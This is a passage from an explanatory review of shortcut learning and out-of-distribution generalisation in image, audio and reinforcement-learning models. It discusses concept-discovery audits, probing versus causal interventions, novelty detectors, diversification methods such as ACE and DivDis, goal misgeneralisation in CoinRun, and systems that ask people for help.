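| Accuracy on the worst group | Unchanged classifier | Suspected shortcuts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
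| Hair colour in portraits | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, three sets of audit pictures | 31.2% | 15.0% to 30.4% | 4.6% to 19.1% |

The improvement over random removal on birds is good evidence that the method found something the classifier relied on. The evidence is weaker on portraits, where the results of random removal varied widely. Methods that retrain a classifier using labels for the shortcut reach about 90% on both tasks, so removing the concepts fixed only part of the problem.

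Removing the concepts from the digit classifier made it perform worse. The method had correctly linked concepts to colour, but Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and digit shape were mixed in the activations, so removing colour also damaged the information about shape.

The method can also raise false alarms. Vitry and colleagues trained some digit classifiers on data with no link between colour and digit. No concept scored above 0.7, and the paper concludes that the method doesn't invent biases. But at the 0.55 threshold used for removal, the method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per classifier, depending on the audit pictures. Removing those concepts reduced accuracy on the worst group from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%.

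A more basic limit is that the method needs mistakes to analyse, and the vessel classifier makes none on photographs from the original kitchen. Its makers would need some photographs of mugs on lawns or toasters on counters, though they wouldn't have to know in advance which feature of those photographs mattered.

### What can the outputs reveal without the internals?

Two other recent studies search for concepts without looking inside the model at all, which helps to show how much internal access adds.

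*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier's classes using only its output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. The language model then revises the description to raise that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. The words that produce the highest probabilities become the description of the class.

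The method showed that a ResNet-50's "snorkel" class often responded to water, waves or sea animals, and its "daisy" class to background vegetation. A ViT's "space bar" class responded to scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible. A daisy classifier that relies on vegetation could easily accept other flowers photographed in a garden, which would look like successful generalisation to new flowers.

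To measure fidelity, Carnemolla and colleagues compared each description with the class's real name, using a similarity score.

| Method | Access to the model | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Internals and pictures | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Internals and pictures | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities only | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Internal access therefore gave no consistent advantage on this measure. But the measure is a poor test of whether a method finds shortcuts. If a classifier recognises snorkels from the sea around them, the accurate description "waves" will score lower than the inaccurate "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect the classifier's bias, so the score alone can't show whether an explanation is wrong or accurately describes a biased classifier.

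A more useful check is whether the descriptions help to fix a known shortcut. The researchers used words such as "branch" and "water" to find training pictures that went against the usual pattern, then retrained the classifiers to do well on them. Accuracy on the worst group reached 88.6% for birds and 90.0% for portraits, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% after ordinary training. Retraining with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%. But each of these benchmarks has one well-known, easily named shortcut, and the search for it started from a hint such as "a picture of a bird".

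UNBOX failed on howler monkeys. The classifier seemed to depend on subtle textures among dense leaves. These are hard to put into words, so revising the description gave little useful feedback. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds a round on two high-end processors, or more than four hours for the 1,000 rounds run on a single class.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

An explanation is easier to judge when the right answer is known. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) created such cases by training matched pairs of sound classifiers. In one pair, both models learned to distinguish applause from four other sounds. The shortcut model trained on applause clips that all contained laughter, while the clean model trained on applause clips without any. Both trained on the same clips of the other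 four sounds.

A planted shortcut is a fair test only if the model learns it, so the researchers tested each shortcut model on clips with and without the companion sound. In four of the five pairs, the model had learned the shortcut.

| Target sound | Companion sound | Balanced accuracy with companion | Balanced accuracy without | What the explanation named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
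| Car | Male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | No clock |

To produce the explanations, Bolaños and colleagues silenced different parts of each clip to find which tenths of a second most affected the answer. Six audio-language models described those moments, and a language model picked out recurring themes. A theme counted if at least three of the six agreed on it.

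The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For wind it gave only "continuous sound", which might still prompt somebody to listen to the clips. It raised no false alarms about companion sounds for the five clean models or for the dog model, which hadn't learned its shortcut.

With so few cases, these rates are very uncertain. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. Finding no false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

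"No false alarms" also has a narrow meaning here. For the clean applause model, the method listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", all of which the researchers could explain. Most of the applause clips did contain crowds, the beeps were probably fragments of music, and the audio-language models had mistaken dense clapping for an explosion. Someone who didn't know which shortcut to expect would have had to investigate all three.

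Methods that use a model's internals would benefit from the same design. For vessels, researchers could train one classifier on mugs photographed only on counters and another on mugs photographed everywhere, confirm that the first had learned the counter rule, and then check whether an internal method finds that rule only in the first.

### Information that the model doesn't use

The main objection to internal evidence is that a model may contain information without using it. A linear probe might detect from the vessel classifier's activations whether a mug has a handle, even if that information doesn't affect the classifier's output. Similarly, a probe that detects "is for drinking from" wouldn't prove that the classifier uses the intended rule.

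Researchers can test whether a classifier uses a piece of information by intervening on its activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If replacing a mug's handle information with that of a handleless beaker changes the answer from "drinking vessel" to "not a drinking vessel", the classifier was using that information.

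*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports such a test on vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token, a set of numbers that collects information about the whole picture, but replacing that token didn't change the answer. Replacing it in the final layers did. In the early layers, replacing the tokens for individual objects changed the answer, even though probes did poorly at reading the count there. Probing alone would therefore have misidentified which tokens affected the answer in both the early and middle layers.

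*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a similar split in very small language models that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information had almost no effect. Blocking one connection, which the models used to look up the most recent open bracket, made them fail. The paper notes that larger models might behave differently.

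The problem also occurs in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a language model's output is truthful. Changing the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the probe flipped the model's behaviour 6.1% of the time. Selecting features by how active they were, as well as by how well they matched the probe, raised this to 17.6%. The probe was therefore a useful starting point, but a poor guide by itself to what caused the behaviour.

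Pictures of a model's internals can mislead too. People often apply a vision transformer's final classifier to each patch of an image to map where the model detects an object. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (*The Explainability Illusion*, 2026) found that these maps make sense for some models, but for others are inverted or unrelated to what the image shows. A map that highlights the counter instead of the mug might mean the model uses the counter, or only that such maps don't work for that model.

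Intervening on the model's activations, as Vitry and colleagues did when they removed concepts, answers much of the objection but has its own difficulties. Removing the handle information from a mug may change nothing if another cue, such as the glaze, is enough by itself. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real picture produces. And a successful intervention shows what the model used on the inputs tested, which may not be what it uses on a wine glass.

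### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to predict a model's behaviour from its internals and then test the prediction. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where, as with the mug photographs, several rules fit the training data. Using only familiar data, they examined the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly each part of the input draws on the others. These patterns let them predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data.

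Disabling the patterns showed that a pattern could work against the rule it predicted. Similarly, a fire engine outside a house is good evidence of a fire, but sending it away would make the fire worse. Internal evidence can therefore be useful for prediction even when it doesn't identify the cause. However, establishing what a pattern predicts requires many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar data is already known.

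Knowing what causes a model's correct answers can also help predict whether it will answer unfamiliar questions correctly. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that identifies the mechanism a language model uses to answer familiar questions correctly, then checks whether the same mechanism is at work on an unfamiliar one. The paper tests the method on five tasks.

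For the vessel classifier, this would mean finding how it recognises mugs and checking whether it processes a wine glass the same way. But a shared mechanism is a good sign only if it is the right one. A classifier that uses the counter rule would process a mug and a wine glass identically if both were on a counter. The same caution applies to the shared circuits that Kempf and colleagues found in CLIP.

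The three concept-discovery studies tested only classes the models had trained on, looking for shortcuts in how they recognise waterbirds, blond hair or applause. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) comes closer, because it considers tests with new class labels. It links poor generalisation to networks that compress their representations of objects too much. That is plausible for mugs, since a network that represents every mug almost identically may have discarded the details needed to recognise a goblet. But the link is a correlation, and researchers usually measure generalisation to new classes with probes trained on labelled examples of those classes.

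*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for current methods. A direct test for vessels would start with many classifiers trained on different collections of mugs. Before showing each classifier any stemware, researchers would examine its internals and record a prediction of whether it would accept wine glasses and reject vases. They would then check whether these predictions matched the classifiers' answers more often than predictions based only on conflict tests using mugs. If the internal evidence didn't predict the answers better than the conflict tests, developers would have little reason to collect it.

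## Can a model notice that a class is new, and what should it do then?

A model that would misclassify a wine glass can avoid the mistake if it detects that the glass is unlike its training pictures and then answers "unknown" or passes the picture to a person. Current image classifiers can detect new classes to some extent, but they often miss those that resemble familiar ones. Detecting that a class is new also doesn't determine whether an existing label should cover it.

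### A score and a threshold

OOD detection is the part of open-set recognition that flags unfamiliar inputs. A detector gives each picture a novelty score and flags the picture if the score is above a threshold. One common score is

novelty = 1 − (the highest probability the classifier gives to any class).

If a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for "coffee mug", 0.35 for "bowl" and 0.10 for "plate", the score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Other detectors measure how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, or how far the photograph is from the nearest training photograph in the network's internal representation.

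Suppose the testers score five photographs of familiar classes and five of wine glasses:

- familiar: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40
- wine glasses: 0.06, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60

| Threshold | Wine glasses missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.30 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

A lower threshold misses fewer wine glasses but flags more mugs, and no threshold gets everything right. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random picture from a new class scores higher than a random picture from a familiar one. Here the wine glass has the higher score in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

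### How well do detectors find new classes?

*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, March 2026) tested whether changing what a network is trained to do makes it better at detecting new classes. It compared ordinary cross-entropy training with three alternatives. Average-precision training rewards a network for ranking pictures of a class above all others. Prototype training pulls each picture towards a central point for its class, and triplet training pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes other classes away.

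The table shows results for networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. "Near" classes resemble the training classes, as wine glasses resemble mugs, and "far" classes are less similar.

| Training | Accuracy on familiar classes | AUROC, near classes | AUROC, far classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Average precision | 86.7% | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| Prototype | 86.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
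| Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training did best here and was the most consistent across the three datasets. On a dataset with only ten classes, triplet training was slightly better at detecting near classes, at 88.9% against 88.2%.

A detector with an AUROC of 83.5% can still miss most pictures from new classes. Suppose the scores of familiar and new pictures follow bell curves of equal width, and the developers accept false alarms on 5% of familiar pictures. A detector with the cross-entropy results would then catch only about 40% of pictures from near classes and 60% from far ones.

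Detectors may be able to do better than these figures, because Genç and colleagues used one fairly small network, ResNet-18, and simple scores. They also paired each kind of training with its own scoring method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Developers can often raise a detector's score by fitting it to examples of new pictures. They usually check the detector by testing it on other pictures from the same collection. Lee and Kang showed in *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026) that this check can be badly misleading, because the detector may have learned to recognise the collection.

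Each detector was fitted twice, once with pictures from the collection used for testing and once with pictures only from other collections. The difference in AUROC between the two versions was called the inflation.

| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
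| 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All of the network's final features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting the detector to all the features seemed to improve it by 9.8 points, but the improvement was only 2.5 points on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, an apparent gain of 13.7 points became a loss of 6.1.

Suppose the makers of the vessel classifier fit a detector to photographs of vases. It could learn to flag anything that resembles a bowl in the way vases do, which would work on other vases but not on tankards. Lee and Kang tested this explanation by giving detectors a list of each picture's distances from all the training classes. In one version they sorted the list by size, which kept the same numbers but removed the information about which distance belonged to which class. Sorting reduced the inflation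 from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100.

For simple linear detectors, they also derived a formula for the loss in separation between familiar and new pictures:

loss = ‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ).

Δ is the shift from the average familiar picture to the average picture in the new collection, and θ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the collections used for fitting. If tankards differ from mugs in the same direction as vases do, θ is zero and no separation is lost. At 60 degrees, half of the possible separation is lost. Across 274 combinations of network and measurements, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

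Fitting to more collections reduced the inflation but didn't remove it. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection caused almost no inflation. Developers who fit anything more complicated should test the detector on a collection it wasn't fitted to, much as Fomin did with malicious prompts. They also need to check that the "new" class wasn't already included under one of the training labels, as receipts were in RVL-CDIP.

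### Should the classifier flag a wine glass?

A classifier should flag or reject a wine glass if the label is "coffee mug", but accept it if the label is "drinking vessel". A novelty score is the same in both cases, because it measures how much the wine glass differs from the training pictures.

Developers therefore can't improve a "drinking vessel" classifier simply by making it more cautious. A threshold low enough to flag flower vases would probably flag wine glasses too, and the classifier would lose much of its ability to extend the label. Training it to accept only objects very similar to the mugs in its training data would have the same effect.

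Novelty is also a poor guide to when the classifier needs help. A full green mug on the kitchen counter may have an unfamiliar colour, but all five rules that fit the mug photographs give the same answer. The classifier needs help more with an empty wine glass on a lawn, because the rules give different answers for it. A system that had all five rules could ask a person about only the wine glass.

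### Training several models to use different cues

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, look for rival rules by training several models together on the same labels. For each training picture, they calculate each model's gradient, a list of how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect its answer. They then add a penalty for each pair of models:

penalty = cos²(gradient of model 1, gradient of model 2).

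The penalty is 1 if the two models are sensitive to exactly the same changes and 0 if their gradients are at right angles. Models can get a low penalty by each relying on a few isolated pixels, so another penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in real pictures. The method needs unlabelled pictures to learn which changes do occur.

Teney and colleagues tested which cues a model uses by showing it collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the same label. In each test, only one still did, so the result showed whether the model was using that picture.

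| Accuracy when only one picture is informative | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Best of eight models, both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained directly on the test condition | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training taught a model only the easiest of the four cues, while the eight fine-tuned models together learned them all. With the gradient penalty alone, even 1,024 models averaged 71.9% across the four tests, compared with 84.8% for the eight fine-tuned models.

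These scores depend on somebody picking the right model for each test, which can't be done using the training labels. On tumour images from hospitals absent from training, the method raised the best model's accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5%, but the best model for one set of hospitals was typically not the best for another. A few labels from the new setting may be enough to choose a model. When the researchers set aside 1% of the test images (fewer than 1,000), the models' accuracy on those images correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracy on the full test.

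For vessels, the method might produce one model that uses handles and another that uses the counter, but it can't guarantee a model that uses the signs that a vessel is for drinking.

### HappyFaces and the two readings of a label

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the company Aligned AI, calls a related aim "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes it as extending a concept sensibly when features that used to occur together no longer do.

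Aligned AI's HappyFaces benchmark is a simple test of this. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the word. A separate, unlabelled set also contains smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of these conflicting images, and a lower mix rate makes the task harder.

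A method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. The benchmark averages their accuracy over all four combinations of face and word. If both classifiers classify by the word, one scores 100% and the other 50%, so the average is 75% even though the method has found only one rule. A score therefore has to be well above 75% to be good evidence that the method has found both. Aligned AI's own method scored about 92%, which is the score other methods have to beat.

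Once a method has both classifiers, it can show a person a smiling face marked "SAD" and ask for the label. The answer determines how to label every image in which the face and the text conflict, whereas an ordinary request for help determines the label of only one image.

The comparison method was DivDis, from Lee et al.'s *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It is designed to find several rules that fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data, then choose among them using a few new labels. It trains the rules to be statistically unrelated on the unlabelled data, so it works best at a mix rate of about 50%. Another method, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains them to disagree as much as possible, which suits a mix rate of 100%.

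Aligned AI's method is called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version that works like this:

1. Train two classifiers on the labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, calculate the probability that they disagree in a particular way. If one gives "happy" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3, the probability that the first says "happy" and the second "sad" is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
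3. Select the images with the highest probabilities, and train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those images only.
4. Repeat, using the updated classifiers.

The developer has to guess the smallest share of images on which the rules could differ. Across six datasets of images and text, ACE did best when the true share was no smaller than this guess and fairly close to it. With a guess of 50%, it did poorly when the true share was lower. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to estimate the share, but they acknowledge that their cut-off is somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

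HappyFaces is an easier case because it has two obvious readings. Armstrong points out that a picture of two identical digits, one above the other, seems to contain two features but contains hundreds, since any curve of either digit could serve as a rule. He thinks the unlabelled data determine which rules matter, because they show which features can occur without each other.

The vessel classifier's makers would therefore need unlabelled photographs for which the rules give different results, such as wine glasses on lawns. Training would then include wine glasses, but without labels.

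### Too many possible rules

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested DivDis and the method from *Agree to Disagree* and found both fragile. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix rate of the unlabelled data didn't suit the method. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

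Training more models to look for more rules didn't help the method from *Agree to Disagree* on bird pictures where the background always matched the bird in training. It scored 57.1% on the worst group with either two models or five. Teney and colleagues did benefit from training more than two, probably because their collages had four separate cues and their method distinguishes models by the pixels they use.

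There is also a mathematical limit, because a flexible enough network could fit the training data and still label new photographs in any way at all. Benoit and colleagues prove that a method can find 2*n* − 1 rules for labelling *n* new photographs, or 15 rules for eight photographs, and still have none that beats guessing, even if every two rules disagree on at least half of the photographs.

In practice, networks are more likely to learn some rules than others, so the search may still find the intended one. But a person can only choose among the rules the method has found, so asking them which is right can't recover the intended rule if the method missed it.

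### Reaching the coin or going right

The same ambiguity affects agents, which are programs that learn to act by earning rewards. In CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels, an agent has to get past obstacles and monsters to collect a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in a random place. They also tested a version of ACE, in which the agent explored 50 of the new kind of level without receiving rewards, then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and reaching the coin. A person looked at an example of success for each and chose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its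 own estimate of that goal as the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

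The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is an overstatement, because the best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. The reported "more than four-fold improvement" compares the agents' gains over always moving right, which were 16.2 points for the ACE agent and 3.6 for the ordinary agent. The ACE agent got the coin in about a fifth more levels than the ordinary agent. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because the ACE agent practised on the new levels and the ordinary agent didn't.

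ACE was proprietary in 2023, which made the result hard for outsiders to check. Daniels and colleagues later published the details of a version for classifiers, but this isn't an independent replication, because Armstrong also co-wrote that paper and the tests used images and text, not CoinRun.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that AI systems detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help, or take a safe fallback action if nobody is available. One example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered work surface and then finds a vase there. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

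Plaut and collaborators (published as Czempin et al., 2026) tested ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help in CoinRun. At every step, the agent could continue or hand control to a mentor who knew the goal. Several sophisticated out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors did no better than asking for help at random. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked when its highest probability for any action was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step, regardless of what was on the screen, so it was more likely to have asked at least once the longer a level lasted.

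Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because moving a small coin is a subtler change than those they were designed for. The agent can see the coin and still be confident about going right. The method that ignored the screen worked because going to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm, so the agent could waste time before asking. That strategy would be bad if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous.

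Abstaining can work when an agent can judge the risk. In another of Plaut's projects, Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks that required software tools. Telling the models to quit in risky or unclear situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't compare this instruction with a general reminder to be safe, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the option to quit.

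Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one situation applies to similar ones. For vessels, finding the right measure of similarity is much of the problem, because a wine glass may look more like a candlestick than like a mug.

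### When is it better to ask than to abstain?

Abstaining has little downside if "unknown" is a harmless answer, as it might be in a program that sorts photographs. But the classifier learns nothing from abstaining, so it will give the same response to the next wine glass. Asking a person can correct the rule, but it takes their time. Plaut notes that the person may also respond too slowly, so the system needs a safe fallback while it waits.

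Suppose that 100 of 10,000 photographs show new classes. A detector that flags 40% of these and 5% of the rest would flag 40 new photographs and 495 familiar ones. A person would have to check all 535, more than nine in ten of which would be familiar, and the detector would still miss 60 new ones.

Asking about rules can take far fewer questions. If the candidates are the five rules for the mug photographs, the best picture to ask about is an empty wine glass on a lawn. The answer "drinking vessel" eliminates all four shortcuts, whereas "not a drinking vessel" eliminates only the intended rule, so more questions would be needed. With many rival rules, each question can at best halve the number remaining, so 1,000 rules would need about ten well-chosen questions, if the right pictures exist and people agree about them.

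Neither approach helps if the model is confidently wrong and nothing reveals the error. A classifier that uses the counter rule may label a toaster on the counter as a drinking vessel with high confidence, so its confidence gives no reason to abstain. A rival model that uses handles would disagree, which would prompt a question. But if every model has learned the counter rule, there will be no disagreement to prompt one.

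Developers can catch some of these errors by having people check a random sample of answers, including the confident ones.
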